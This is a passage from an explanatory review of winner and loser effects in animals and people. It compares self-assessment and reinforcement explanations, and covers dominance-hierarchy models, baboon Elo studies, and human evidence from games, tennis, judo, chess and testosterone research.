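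The built-in reward for aggression may differ from the benefit that aggression brings. In a later version of the model, Leimar and Bshary found that this reward evolved to between 0.57 and 0.95, depending on how individuals competed to reproduce and what injuries cost them (*Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, 2022). McNamara, Dall and colleagues found that in animals that learn by reinforcement, evolution readily produces biases in how rewarding each action seems (*The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, 2024). An animal may therefore find attacking rewarding beyond what it gains from any particular fight. This is still not a status motive, because the reward comes from the aggressive act and not from rank.

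### Two explanations or one?

Perkes and Laskowski point out that reinforcement learning and Bayesian updating are closely related. An animal that learns to predict rewards well will behave much as if it had calculated its strength correctly. But a Bayesian animal has a model of the world that includes its own size and how contests work, while an animal that learns only by reinforcement doesn't need one.

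Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, doubt that real animals use full Bayesian updating in a complex social group, where each would need to track everything relevant about its rivals. They expect evolution to favour simpler rules that work reasonably well. Fawcett and Mowles (2013), in *Assessments of fighting ability need not be cognitively complex*, similarly argue that very simple mechanisms can make an animal in a single fight respond to its own strength or its opponent's, so behaviour that looks like careful assessment may need little thought. They also warn that correlations between size and fight length are of limited use for distinguishing kinds of assessment.

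Testing winners against opponents of several sizes might separate the explanations. An animal that only thinks it is slightly bigger should still yield to a much larger opponent, whereas one with a reinforced habit of fighting might attack any opponent. The next table compares two animals that start from the same values and take account of their opponent's size. The first follows Perkes and Laskowski's formulas and raises its estimate from 50 to 56. The second becomes more inclined to fight by a fixed amount on the logistic scale.

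| Opponent's size | Before the win | After, higher self-assessment | After, reinforced tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The figures are levels of effort under self-assessment and chances of fighting under reinforcement, but the pattern is the same. Both processes have their largest effect when the animals are evenly matched, and no realistic experiment could distinguish 0.09 from 0.12. The test would detect only a crude form of reinforcement that ignores the opponent.

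### When rivals do the learning

If the winner effect depends on rivals detecting a winner, the important change takes place in the opponent. Rivals might recognise a winner by its smell, posture or sounds. *No need to look at the score* (Jarrett, 2014) describes research by Philip Furley and Geoffrey Schweizer in which observers could tell from athletes' body language who was winning. But this doesn't show that opponents who notice the signals give way.

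*Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa* reports on 33 fights in which a male hissing cockroach faced an opponent 10–25% heavier. The lighter male's behaviour in the minute before the fight did not reliably predict whether he would win. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, it scored 0.67, which was not statistically significant. His behaviour over the whole fight scored 0.96.

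This is weak evidence against the social-cue explanation. Earlier winners in this experiment were not significantly more likely to win, so there was no winner effect for a signal to explain. The researchers also recorded movements and hisses but not smells.

The mosquitofish experiment by Zang and colleagues is more informative, because the rival in the cylinder could not give way. Earlier winners were still more willing than earlier losers to swim past him, so winning or losing must have changed the males themselves. They may have judged their own strength differently, or learned to approach or avoid rivals.

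Rivals could also yield to past winners even if winning is unrelated to strength. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes a model by van Doorn and colleagues in which all individuals are equally able. In one stable outcome, earlier winners act aggressively and earlier losers do not, so they avoid fighting. Each individual does best to follow the pattern because the others follow it, much as drivers keep to one side of the road. The model also has a paradoxical stable outcome in which the loser of a fight takes the higher position.

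### Experiments that could separate them

Self-assessment and reinforcement both predict that a surprising victory over a larger rival will have a large effect, so finding one would not show which explanation is right. The win is strong evidence of the animal's strength, and it is also an unexpected reward. In the reinforcement example, an animal that expected a reward of 0.2 has a prediction error of 0.8 after a win, four times that of an animal that expected 0.8. If surprising wins had no more effect than easy ones, that would count against both explanations.

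One way to test the two explanations is to vary the prize without giving the animals any information about their strength. Suppose all the animals beat similar opponents in similar fights, and the experimenter then removes the losers and gives food to half the winners, chosen at random. If winners learn that they are strong (self-assessment), the two groups should not differ, because they have the same evidence of strength. If they learn that fighting brings rewards (reinforcement), the fed winners should fight more.

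Feeding some of the losers makes the test sharper, because the two explanations then predict changes in opposite directions.

| | Self-assessment predicts | Reinforcement predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Win, food | More fighting | Large increase in fighting |
| Win, no food | More fighting | Smaller increase or none |
| Loss, food | Less fighting | More fighting, if the food outweighs the defeat |
| Loss, no food | Less fighting | Less fighting or no change |

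Food makes an animal stronger and less hungry, so the other animals in the experiment should get the same meal at a time unconnected with the fight. Winning may also be rewarding in itself, as the previous section suggests, so reinforcement could still explain why animals fight more after a win without food. The experiment should therefore compare animals that had the same result but different prizes.

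Existing experiments often change both an animal's evidence of its strength and its reward for fighting. The winning cichlids in the study by Lerena and colleagues, for example, gained a shelter along with evidence of strength. Testosterone injections after a win come closer to changing only the reward, but they also helped California mice that had not fought.

Winning a prize may also make an animal value that prize more, which is different from judging itself to be stronger or having its tendency to fight reinforced. *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* cites an experiment on a parasitic wasp, *Eupelmus vuilleti*, whose females fight over the insects in which they lay their eggs. The wasps showed a winner effect but no loser effect. Some models of self-assessment predict that a winner effect cannot persist without a loser effect, so the researchers proposed that winning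 had made the wasps value the prize more. An experimenter could test this by rewarding winners with one kind of prize and then having them fight over another.

The fly experiments are a problem for both main explanations. Male olive fruit flies that had either won twice or lost twice were more aggressive than inexperienced males and won more fights. In the Bayesian example, two losses should lower an animal's belief in its strength from 0.50 to about 0.16. Reinforcement also doesn't explain why an animal would fight harder after two fights that brought it nothing. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned the flies to win or lose, but this cannot explain the losers' later success, because it should have made the losers worse fighters on average. When the same team assigned results at random in a related species, the Mediterranean fruit fly, two defeats again made males more aggressive and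 more successful.

Practice is one possible explanation, but flies that had won or lost twice without any physical fighting also did better than inexperienced ones. Arousal is another possible explanation, since the flies rested for only 5 or 15 minutes between contests. An experimenter who tested only the winners would have seen what looked like an ordinary winner effect.

### When does success correct itself?

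A false belief in one's own strength tends to correct itself if the animal keeps fighting. In the Bayesian example, a weak animal that has won twice by luck thinks it has an 84.5% chance of being strong. If it then wins only 30% of its fights, its losses will outnumber its wins by an average of 0.4 per fight, and after about five fights its estimate will be back to 50%.

An animal that underestimates its strength has a harder time correcting the mistake. A strong animal has a 9% chance of losing its first two fights, and if it then stops fighting, it gets no further evidence and may never learn that it is strong. This happens in Fawcett and Johnstone's model, where an animal's record changes only when both sides are prepared to fight, and many individuals get stuck playing Dove. In Perkes and Laskowski's model, animals usually recover from early bad luck because they can still win while making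 little effort. Overconfidence can also persist for lack of evidence, because an animal whose rivals always yield never learns how it would do against one that fought back.

Confidence can also reinforce itself, because an animal that tries harder when it feels strong will win more often and may take those wins as further proof of strength. Suppose extra effort lets a weak animal win 60% of its fights, but it still interprets each result as if weak animals won only 30%. Its belief that it is strong will rise towards certainty. Perkes and Laskowski's animals avoid this error because they allow for effort when they interpret a result.

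McNamara and Houston, in *If animals know their own fighting ability*, found that there are fewer fights in a Hawk–Dove game when animals know their own ability. Those above a certain level fight, and those below it yield. But evolution does not always favour accurate self-assessment. Ross (2011), in *Overestimating Your Own Abilities May Be an Evolutionary Boost*, describes a model in which overconfident individuals do better when the prize is large compared with the harm from conflict, because they claim prizes that more realistic individuals would leave to others.

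Reinforcement slows as the animal comes to expect its rewards, but it reverses only when results are worse than expected. An animal that meets stronger rivals or gets injured has a negative prediction error and becomes less inclined to fight. If rivals keep yielding, nothing reduces its inclination to fight. Growing prizes can increase it further, since each one exceeds what the animal has learned to expect.

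Leimar and Bshary tested the extreme case by removing both injury and the risk of death from their original 2022 model. The simulated animals kept fighting and did not submit. No hierarchies formed, and the best fighters had no more offspring than the others. In this model, injury and the risk of death stop escalation, because without them evolution favours animals that never learn to give up.

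## What happens in groups, including primate groups, when winners keep winning?

In groups of up to about ten animals, dominance hierarchies are often linear or nearly so. In a linear hierarchy, the top animal dominates all the others, the second dominates all but the first, and so on. Biologists have two main explanations. Ranks may follow from differences that existed before the animals met, such as size, or winner and loser effects may turn a few early results into a lasting order.

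### How equals sort into ranks

Chance alone seldom produces a linear hierarchy in larger groups. If three equally matched animals each fight the other two once, there are eight possible sets of results. Two of these are cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The other six are linear, so the chance of a linear hierarchy is 75%. It falls to 37.5% with four animals and to about 1 in 6,700 with eight.

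H. G. Landau showed mathematically in 1951 that differences in ability alone do not produce the hierarchies seen in nature, but that adding winner and loser effects does. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022), in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, explain why differences in ability are not enough. Most animals in a group are close to average, so the outcomes of many of their fights are nearly random, which produces cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

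In a model that Bonabeau and colleagues published in 1996, every animal starts with a status of zero and moves around a grid, fighting those it runs into. Higher status makes an animal more likely to win. According to *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, the winner's status rises by 1 after each fight and the loser's falls by a fixed amount. At every time step, all statuses shrink towards zero, as if the animals were forgetting their fights.

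Ranks form only if animals fight often enough to outpace forgetting. Suppose each fight widens the gap between two animals by 10% on average, because the leader is more likely to win, and forgetting closes 5% of the gap at each step. If the animals fight at every step, the gap grows. If they fight only at every fourth step, fighting widens the gap by about 2.5% per step, and forgetting keeps them equal. In the simulations, all animals stay equal below a critical population density, and ranks appear above it. A winner effect that fades within an hour, as in pumpkinseed sunfish, may therefore do little to build a hierarchy unless rivals meet often.

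Charlotte Hemelrijk's model, DomWorld, gives each animal a score for its fighting power. Its chance of winning is its own score divided by the sum of the two animals' scores. After the fight, the loser's score falls and the winner's rises by

step size × (1 − the winner's chance of winning beforehand).

In the following example, four animals start with 10 points each, and the step size is 4. D does not fight, so its score stays at 10.

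| Result | A's chance beforehand | Points gained | A | B | C | A's chance against D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| A beats B | 50% | 2.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 55% |
| A beats C | 55% | 1.8 | 13.8 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 58% |
| A beats B | 63% | 1.5 | 15.3 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 60% |

A has never fought D, so its growing advantage over D is a winner effect in the strict sense. If B had won the third fight in an upset, A would have lost most of that advantage. B would have gained 2.5 points, leaving A on 11.3 and B on 10.5.

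This rule does not favour the leader on average. Before the third fight, A has a 63% chance of gaining 1.5 points and a 37% chance of losing 2.5, so the expected gain and loss cancel out. The scores still spread apart, just as people who start with equal money and bet on coin tosses soon have unequal amounts. The top animal may therefore have got there only through luck in its early fights.

### Do hens understand their hierarchy?

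Lindquist and Chase tested models of this kind against detailed records of 14 groups of four hens, with an average of 518 interactions per group. The hens quickly formed highly linear hierarchies. A hen often attacked another several times in a row, and often retaliated at once if the victim attacked back.

Lindquist and Chase found that their mathematical versions of the Bonabeau, Dugatkin and Hemelrijk models produced less linear hierarchies than the hens did. They concluded that hens know their group's hierarchy and actively try to make it linear. For example, a hen might watch other hens fight, or infer that a bird that beats her superior would also beat her.

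Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk point out that this test left out the animals' positions in space, an important part of DomWorld. In the full model, losers flee and end up at the edge of the group while dominant animals gather in the centre, so animals mostly meet others of similar rank. A low-ranking animal therefore has few chances of a lucky win over the leader, the kind of result that changes the scores most.

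The full model resembled the hens in many ways, and removing either space or the winner and loser effects made it much less like them. The match in linearity is weak evidence because the researchers increased the step size until the model's hierarchies were as linear as the hens'. The patterns they did not tune the model to match are a better test. Even so, the model shows only that hens could form such hierarchies without understanding them, and real hens may still learn by watching.

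### Winner effects alone, loser effects alone

In Lee Dugatkin's 1997 model, animals can refuse to fight. Each is aggressive only if its fighting ability compares favourably enough with its opponent's. With only a winner effect, every animal ended up with a clear rank. With only a loser effect, one animal clearly came out on top, but the order below it was uncertain because the others seldom fought.

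As a simplified example, suppose an animal fights only if it rates itself at 80% or more of its opponent's starting ability, and each loss lowers its self-rating by 10%. After three losses, its rating is 73% and it stops fighting. Two animals that have stopped fighting avoid each other, so neither comes to outrank the other. With a winner effect alone, self-ratings never fall, so all the animals keep fighting and produce enough results to rank them.

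Clear ranks can therefore take a lot of fighting to establish. In the simulations in *Models of winner and loser effects*, strong winner effects combined with weak loser effects made the group more aggressive and the hierarchy harder to form and maintain. Weak winner effects combined with strong loser effects made the hierarchy easier to form and kept ranks stable. In these models, mainly the losers calm the group, so the size of the loser effect matters a great deal, but it is still unresolved. If a defeat cuts an animal's odds of winning to a fifth, as Rutte and colleagues estimated, groups should settle with much less fighting than if winning and losing have equal effects.

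Repeated wins or losses can have lasting effects on an animal's rank in a group. Dehnen, Arbon and colleagues describe an experiment on Amazon mollies, a freshwater fish, in *How feedback and feed-forward mechanisms link determinants of social dominance*. Twenty weeks later, fish that had repeatedly won early in life were at the top of groups of three, and those that had repeatedly lost were at the bottom.

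### More winning, less fighting

An animal can win more often while fighting less, because its opponents learn to yield. Suppose two animals meet ten times a month. In the first month they fight eight times, and the stronger one wins six of the ten meetings. By the sixth month the weaker one always yields, so the stronger one wins all ten without a fight.

In Leimar and Bshary's simulated groups, each pair had ten opportunities for a contest, but the overwhelming majority settled their relationship in the first. Most of the fighting and injuries came early. In some later contests, one animal displayed and the other submitted without a fight. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* reaches a similar result by a different method. When animals use the best level of aggression, a hierarchy forms quickly, and after that the two animals in a contest are never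 both aggressive.

Dehnen and colleagues report that animals in small, stable groups can often recognise one another and remember who won, and that subordinates submit without provocation. Most of a top-ranking animal's daily successes may come from this kind of submission rather than from winner effects in the strict sense.

Winners can become more willing to start fights even as fights become rarer. In one version of DomWorld, an animal first imagines the fight and attacks only if it wins the imagined one. With the final scores in the earlier table, A would attack B at 70% of its opportunities and B would attack A at 30%, compared with 50% for each at the start. If the two have equally many opportunities, the total number of attacks is unchanged, but A makes a larger share of them. Fights become rarer only if B retreats when A attacks.

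Winning can also reduce the need to fight. Dehnen and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry male fruit flies fought harder over food than fed ones, and male house crickets fought harder over a female if they had not recently had access to one. An animal whose victories have brought it food and mates may care less about the next contest. But the food can make it bigger and stronger, and so more likely to win. A well-fed animal may therefore keep winning even if its earlier victories had no effect on its self-assessment, its hormones or its readiness to attack.

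### Behaviour to suit one's rank

Smith and Dukas propose that winner and loser effects exist because they lead to "rank-dependent optimal behaviour", meaning that animals behave in ways that suit their likely rank. A winner is probably strong, so it benefits from acting assertively, which can deter challengers and spare it further fights. A loser is probably weak and does better to avoid further confrontation. Fighting carries a considerable risk of injury. In one survey in western Canada, 95% of male deer, elk and moose older than two and a half years had scars from fighting.

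The benefit to losers is less obvious, because an animal that stays safe but never breeds leaves no offspring. Smith and Dukas suggest that losers may be waiting for a dominant rival to weaken or die. Subordinate cichlids, for example, quickly change their behaviour and hormones when the dominant fish dies. Losers may also find other ways to breed. Low-ranking male chimpanzees often lead a female away from the group for days or weeks, before she is fertile and competition for her becomes intense. These consortships account for about 30% of conceptions.

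Examples like these show that low-ranking animals have options, but not that a recent defeat makes them use them. A male chimpanzee that leaves with a female may have been low-ranking for years. An experiment on fruit flies is more relevant because it compared males that had won contests with males that had lost. The losers were less successful at mating but more successful after mating, possibly because they invested more in each mating.

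The account is also hard to test, because waiting, sneaking and leaving the group could all count as behaviour suited to low rank, so almost anything a loser does might seem to fit. The olive fruit flies described earlier are an exception, because two defeats made them more aggressive. The cichlids studied by Lerena and colleagues also pose a difficulty, because they already had a place in a group and should have learned little about their rank from one staged contest. Yet the contest changed their later success whether they ranked high or low. Perhaps a contest against an outsider helps a fish judge other outsiders, even if its rank at home is settled.

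Smith and Dukas acknowledge that few studies have directly analysed how loser effects benefit the animals that show them. In a later paper, *Adaptive significance of winner and loser effects* (Smith and Dukas, 2025), they write that there is strong evidence for winner and loser effects, but that nobody had critically examined their evolutionary benefits, especially those of loser effects.

### Fifteen years of baboon contests

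The best evidence of a winner effect in non-human primates comes from wild baboons in Amboseli, Kenya. Franz, McLean and colleagues (2015), in *Self-organizing dominance hierarchies in a wild primate population*, studied how male ranks changed over time. According to Dehnen and colleagues, the record covers more than 15,000 interactions between pairs over 15 years.

The researchers extended the Elo rating, a method first used to rank chess players. Each male has a score, and the difference between two males' scores gives each one's chance of winning. After a contest, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, with a larger change if the result was a surprise. The arithmetic resembles DomWorld's, but Elo ratings are usually used to estimate ability from results, whereas under a winner effect the result itself changes the animal's later chances.

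Franz and colleagues found both winner and loser effects in male baboons, even though differences between the males strongly influenced who won. This was the first such evidence from a wild population. Past wins and losses had less influence on hybrid males than on yellow baboons, the main species in the study. The researchers suggest that susceptibility to the effects may be partly genetic, although the two groups of males could also have differed in other ways.

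A record of natural contests is weaker evidence than an experiment because a male's strength changes over the years. Suppose winning has no effect on a young male, who wins five of ten contests one year and, having grown, eight of ten the next. If his chance of winning is constant within each year, he will still win about 68% of the contests that follow a win and 59% of those that follow a loss, because more of his wins come in the stronger year. A rating that tracks his progress can reduce this problem, but it reflects his growth only through his results.

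Changes in ability make these effects harder to measure, which is a realistic problem in baboons. Kitchen (2009) reports that rank in male chacma baboons, a related species, depends largely on condition and fighting ability, and that reversals are common. Franz and colleagues suggest that changing abilities may also be one reason the effects exist, since an animal benefits from responding to recent results when its rivals are getting stronger or weaker.

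Researchers have not staged randomised contests between baboons or chimpanzees, as they have with killifish. *Dynamics of Intersexual Dominance and Adult Sex-Ratio in Wild Vervet Monkeys* cites earlier research on rhesus monkeys as evidence of the winner effect in primates, but notes that nobody had tested for it in vervets.

The vervet study instead examines DomWorld's prediction that females outrank more of the males in groups that contain more males. In the model, males in such groups fight one another more, so more of them have recently lost and females beat them more often. Finding this pattern in wild monkeys would fit a loser effect in males, but females might also gain rank in such groups for other reasons, such as support from allies.

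### Rank without victories

For many female primates, the mother is the most important influence on rank. *Complex sources of variance in female dominance rank in a nepotistic society* (2015), a study of yellow baboons, reports that in many monkeys, an adult daughter is usually expected to rank just below her mother, and younger sisters above older ones. Family support helps to create such hierarchies. Young vervets, for example, gain rank partly through alliances with relatives, and infants of high-ranking mothers often outrank others. A young monkey can therefore win because relatives might come to its aid, whatever its own strength or past results.

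Winning or losing a contest seems to have little influence on rank once such a hierarchy is stable. *To grunt or not to grunt* fitted Elo ratings to two groups of female olive baboons, using about four years of records for one and three for the other. The ratings fitted best when each contest changed them by close to zero points. Without adjustment for recent wins, the females' existing scores correctly predicted 92% of outcomes in one group and 82% in the other. This does not rule out a winner effect, because when the higher-ranking female nearly always wins, there are few unexpected victories that could reveal one.

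Alliances matter for males too. Male crested macaques, for example, use coalitions to improve their later rank. If researchers record only who won and who lost each contest, they could mistake a male with new allies for one whose confidence had grown.

Female chimpanzees can rise without defeating the animals above them. They queue for rank, starting near the bottom and reaching a high position by the end of their lives, while males compete for it. *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status* also identifies a problem with standard Elo ratings, which give every animal the same starting score. A chimpanzee that already ranks high will gain points for a long time until her score matches her rank, and her record will look like a climb up the hierarchy. Newton-Fisher (2017), in *Modeling Social Dominance*, adapted the ratings for chimpanzees to account for contests before the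 study began and for the intensity of each contest. Intensity matters because a quiet retreat and a serious fight may both count as one win, although they could affect the animals very differently.

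## Do people who win become more likely to win again?

Randomised contests are much easier to arrange between people than between baboons or chimpanzees. Smith and Dukas ran an experiment with a reading test as well as the shooting game described earlier. In both experiments, students randomly assigned an early success did better on the next task.

### A shooting game and a reading test

In the shooting game, each student fought one opponent until 15 minutes had passed or either side had made 40 kills. A player's score was kills minus deaths. Smith and Dukas arranged a win or a loss by changing how much damage the first opponent's shots did, adjusting for the student's gaming experience. Assigned winners averaged 21 points in this round, and assigned losers averaged −20. In the second round, the earlier winners scored significantly higher than the earlier losers (p < 0.001).

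For the reading test, 166 students read two passages online and answered five questions on each. Some had easy passages, answered 80% of the questions correctly, and were then falsely told that they ranked in the top tenth. The others had hard passages, answered 39% correctly, and were falsely told that they ranked in the bottom tenth. Everyone then read the same two moderately difficult passages, and the students who had succeeded earlier did better again, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.04).

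The reading result is also harder to interpret. The size of the effect varied with how much the students normally read (p = 0.02), which Smith and Dukas do not discuss, so the average may combine a large effect in some readers with none in others. The students also had no opponent, so the test is evidence that success can improve later performance, not that winners are more likely to win again. Even in the shooting game, the analysis compared scores rather than how many students beat their second opponent.

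Smith and Dukas had expected weaker effects in women, but found no significant difference between the sexes in either experiment.

### Larger effects than reported

The paper gives effect sizes of d = 0.25 for the game and d = 0.16 for the reading test, but these figures match Cohen's f, not Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. Cohen's f is the square root of the F statistic divided by its degrees of freedom. With two groups of equal size, d is twice f.

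| | Calculation | Cohen's f | Cohen's d | Chance that an earlier winner outscores an earlier loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting game | √(13.26 / 215) | 0.25 | about 0.50 | 64% |
| Reading test | √(4.17 / 154) | 0.16 | about 0.33 | 59% |

The effects were therefore about twice as large as the paper suggests. The last column shows how one randomly chosen student from each group would compare if scores followed a bell curve. In the game, the difference was about four points, a tenth of the gap the experimenters had created in the first round.

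### Was it the win or the easy task?

Neither the game nor the reading test had a neutral group. In both experiments, the assigned winners and losers also had different experiences apart from the result. In the game, assigned losers faced a more damaging opponent, so each duel ended sooner and they had less time to practise aiming. Hard reading passages may have tired students more, and tired students would do worse on the next passage whatever the feedback.

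Frustration is harder to classify. *Winning Isn't Everything*, which analysed about 55 people, reports that randomly assigned losers of a rigged competition ended up in a worse mood than winners. If losing caused the bad mood, and the mood caused the next poor performance, that would be a genuine loser effect. But if the students were frustrated by the difficulty of the task, they might have done just as badly without being told they had lost.

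The prizes could have mattered too. Smith and Dukas offered $50 to the two best performers in each experiment and $25 to the two runners-up. A student who had just lost by 20 points and thought both rounds counted had little reason to keep trying.

One solution is to give everyone the same first task and let chance decide who wins. Kubitz, Page and Wan (2024), in *Momentum in contests and its underlying behavioral mechanisms*, came close to this with 297 students and university staff. Participants had up to seven minutes to type eight-character strings backwards, and won a cash prize if they completed more than a randomly chosen opponent. They then played again for a separate prize against a new opponent.

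Suppose two people each complete 40 strings. One wins against an opponent who completed 38, and the other loses to an opponent who completed 42. Because they performed equally well, any later difference between people like them must come from winning or losing. Kubitz and colleagues found that winners completed more strings than losers in the next contest and were more likely to win it. Of the human experiments, this one best fits the strict definition of the winner effect, but its results could mean that winners improved, losers got worse, or both.

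The margin of victory made no detectable difference. If winning worked by raising people's confidence in their ability, a big win should have helped more than a narrow one. Kubitz and colleagues think it more likely that winners came to care more about the next prize and losers came to care less. Biologists have proposed something similar for the parasitic wasps described earlier.

### When a lead changes the stakes

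In many contests, an early win brings the final prize closer, which can change how hard each side tries. Economists call this "strategic momentum". They use "psychological momentum" for a tendency to repeat success that doesn't come from incentives.

Suppose two equally good players compete in a best-of-three match for a prize worth 100. If they reach a third round, each has an even chance of winning but spends effort worth 10, so reaching it is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each player. The next table shows what each gains by winning the second round rather than losing it.

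| How the third round is decided | Player who won the first round | Player who lost the first round |
|---|---|---|
| By effort | 100 − 40 = 60 | 40 − 0 = 40 |
| By a die | 100 − 50 = 50 | 50 − 0 = 50 |

In an ordinary three-round match, the winner of the first round has more to gain than the loser and should try harder in the second, even if the first win had no psychological effect. In a laboratory experiment, Descamps, Ke and Page (2020, *How success breeds success*) removed this difference in some matches by letting a die decide the last round, so that nobody had to spend effort on it. In other matches a die decided the first round, so the early win carried no information about who was better. They found that early success improved later performance, and Kubitz and colleagues report that the winners seemed to become more confident and put in more effort as a result.

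Incentives can also make winners try less hard. In an experiment by Lauber and March, people who won their first match in a small tournament increased their effort in the second under one prize structure and reduced it under another. A general boost from winning can't explain both results, though Lauber and March also found signs of psychological momentum.

Tennis offers a simple test of whether winning itself makes a player more likely to win again, because when players have won one set each, both have the same amount to gain from the third. Malueg and Yates (2010) studied equally skilled players and found that the winner of the first set was more likely to win the second. But when the match went to a third set, the winner of the second had no significant advantage. Incentives alone would predict both results.

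### Close calls in tennis

Page and Coates (2017) looked for a psychological effect in tennis sets that ended in a tie-break, a short contest for points that decides a set when each player has won six games. They reasoned that winning a very close tie-break is largely a matter of luck. According to Smith and Dukas, men who won a close tie-break were more likely to win the next set against a similarly ranked opponent, but women were not.

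In *Tennis*, Gelman (2009) published on his blog a debate, prompted by an earlier version of this research, about whether close tie-breaks really are random. Page had found that the winner of a close first-set tie-break won about half a game more than his opponent in the second set. Page put the effect of winning the tie-break at one game, because the same player would have won about half a game less than his opponent if he had lost it.

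Guy Molyneux objected that a long tie-break is poor evidence that the players are equal. Once the score is 6–6, a player must lead by two points to win, and each player serves one of the next two points. If both win 67% of the points they serve, the chance that they are level again after two points is 0.67² + 0.33² = 56%. If one wins 72% and the other 62%, the chance is 0.72 × 0.62 + 0.28 × 0.38 = 55%. Players this unequal therefore have long tie-breaks almost as often as equal ones, but the better server wins 61% of them.

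Page replied that in tie-breaks of 20 points or more, winners and losers had almost identical seedings and betting odds. He also found that players who won a close tie-break in the second set had not done better in the first, as they should have if they were simply better players. Molyneux accepted that this was a strong argument. He suggested instead that players learn about each other during a match, which would give one of them an advantage that carries into later sets but would not affect earlier ones.

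Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Does Success Breed Success?*, found a better source of luck in tennis balls that bounce very close to the line. Professionals can aim near the line but can't control the last few millimetres, so whether such a ball lands in or out is nearly random. Men who won a point this way were more likely to win the next one, but women were not. Gauriot and Page note that the effect may not be psychological, since it also fits a difference in incentives between the player who is ahead and the one who is behind.

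Neither tennis study tests the strict winner effect, because the players face the same opponent before and after the win. Losing could discourage the opponent, and that alone would be enough to produce both results.

### Bronze medals in judo

Judo tournaments avoid both problems, since the fight for bronze is usually against a new opponent and neither fighter has a later round to think about. A fighter who loses in the quarter-finals can win an extra round and then fight for bronze against someone who has just lost a semi-final. Both have won one and lost one of their last two fights, but in the opposite order. The order depends partly on whether the draw matches a fighter with a future finalist in the quarter-final or the semi-final.

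*Psychological Momentum and Gender* (Cohen-Zada, Krumer and Shtudiner, 2016) found that among men, the higher-ranked fighter was about 18 percentage points more likely to win if he had just won and his opponent had just lost than if he had just lost and his opponent had just won. It found no significant effect in women. Selection is unlikely to explain the men's result, because the fighters who had just won were ranked lower on average.

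Cohen-Zada and colleagues conclude that a recent win would give one of two equal fighters a 68% chance of winning, which appears to overstate the effect. The 18 points are the difference between having the advantage and facing an opponent who has it, so equal fighters would have chances of about 59% and 41%. Part of that gap may be a loser effect, since the semi-final loser has just missed a chance at gold.

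The sex difference is uncertain too. The researchers had only about 100 pairs of bronze-medal opponents of each sex, which gives a margin of error of roughly 18 points, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect in women. They suggest that testosterone explains the difference but did not measure it. Smith and Dukas, by contrast, found similar effects in both sexes, and Kubitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Gill and Prowse in which women were more likely than men to do worse after a loss.

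### Football and online chess

*Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* (Gee, Seese and colleagues, 2025) describes a football study by Gauriot and Page that compared goals scored just before half-time with similar shots that hit the post. Whether such a shot goes in is close to random, because it depends on a small difference in the ball's path. Smith and Dukas report that the study found no winner or loser effect. But a goal also changes the score, and a team that is ahead may choose to defend, which could hide a psychological benefit of scoring.

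Gee and colleagues' own study has far more data. The chess site Lichess pairs players with opponents of similar ability and assigns the colours at random. The researchers analysed about 590,000 one-minute games by 36 players of moderate ability and 197,000 by 23 grandmasters, allowing for colour and any difference in rating. For most players, winning the previous game rather than losing it made little or no difference to the chance of winning the next. Estimates for individual players ranged from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 3. The results were similar when the researchers used the last ten games instead of one, or games with three minutes per player.

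Good and bad days should make wins cluster even without a winner effect, so these small estimates are strong evidence against a large effect in online chess. But the study could have missed a change in how readily players seek another game. If a player stops after a painful loss, the researchers have no next game in that session to count.

Experience may explain why the chess players differed from the students. The moderate players had played an average of more than 16,000 one-minute games each, and under Bayesian updating, one more win should hardly change how someone with that much evidence judges their own ability. The grandmasters fit this explanation less well because they showed slightly more sign of an effect than the others, although their results were also consistent with no effect.

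### Fourth place

Narrowly missing a prize may even be associated with greater success over the following years. In *Early career setback and future achievement in professional sports*, Maity, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed track and field athletes under 21 after their first major final. Over the next four years, bronze medallists won an average of 1.35 medals, while fourth-placed athletes won 1.72. When the two met again, the fourth-placed athlete did better 59% of the time. Gold medallists still did best, with 3.18 medals, and fifth-placed athletes won only 0.91, so losing was not generally an advantage.

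The same researchers studied tennis players who had lost in the last qualifying round. When someone withdrew from the main tournament, a "lucky loser" took their place, and the next player in line just missed out. The players who just missed out went on to win a larger share of their matches than the lucky losers, even though they had been ranked lower. Maity and colleagues warn that unmeasured factors such as coaching could have contributed to these patterns. The tennis comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of winning, because both players had lost their last match and one simply got another chance to play.

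## Does winning make people more aggressive, more competitive or less honest?

A person can perform better after a win without becoming more aggressive, keener to compete or less honest, so researchers have to measure each of these separately. Many have expected testosterone to link winning to later behaviour. Mazur's biosocial model makes this claim, and also predicts that losers' testosterone falls and makes them submit. The predictions were based on male rhesus monkeys, whose testosterone rose sharply after victories and fell after defeats. In 1980, Mazur and Lamb reported a similar rise in male tennis players after wins.

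### How much does testosterone rise?

Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans*, combined 60 results from more than 2,500 people. Testosterone rose by about 8% on average in winners and hardly changed in losers. The difference between winners and losers was small (0.20 standard deviations) and varied widely across studies.

| Type of contest | Everyone | Men | Women |
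|---|---|---|---|
| All contests | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Outside the laboratory | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| In the laboratory | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Decided by the competitors | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Rigged by the experimenters | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.10 |

No figure for women or for rigged contests was statistically significant. The 0.61 for women outside the laboratory comes from only five results.

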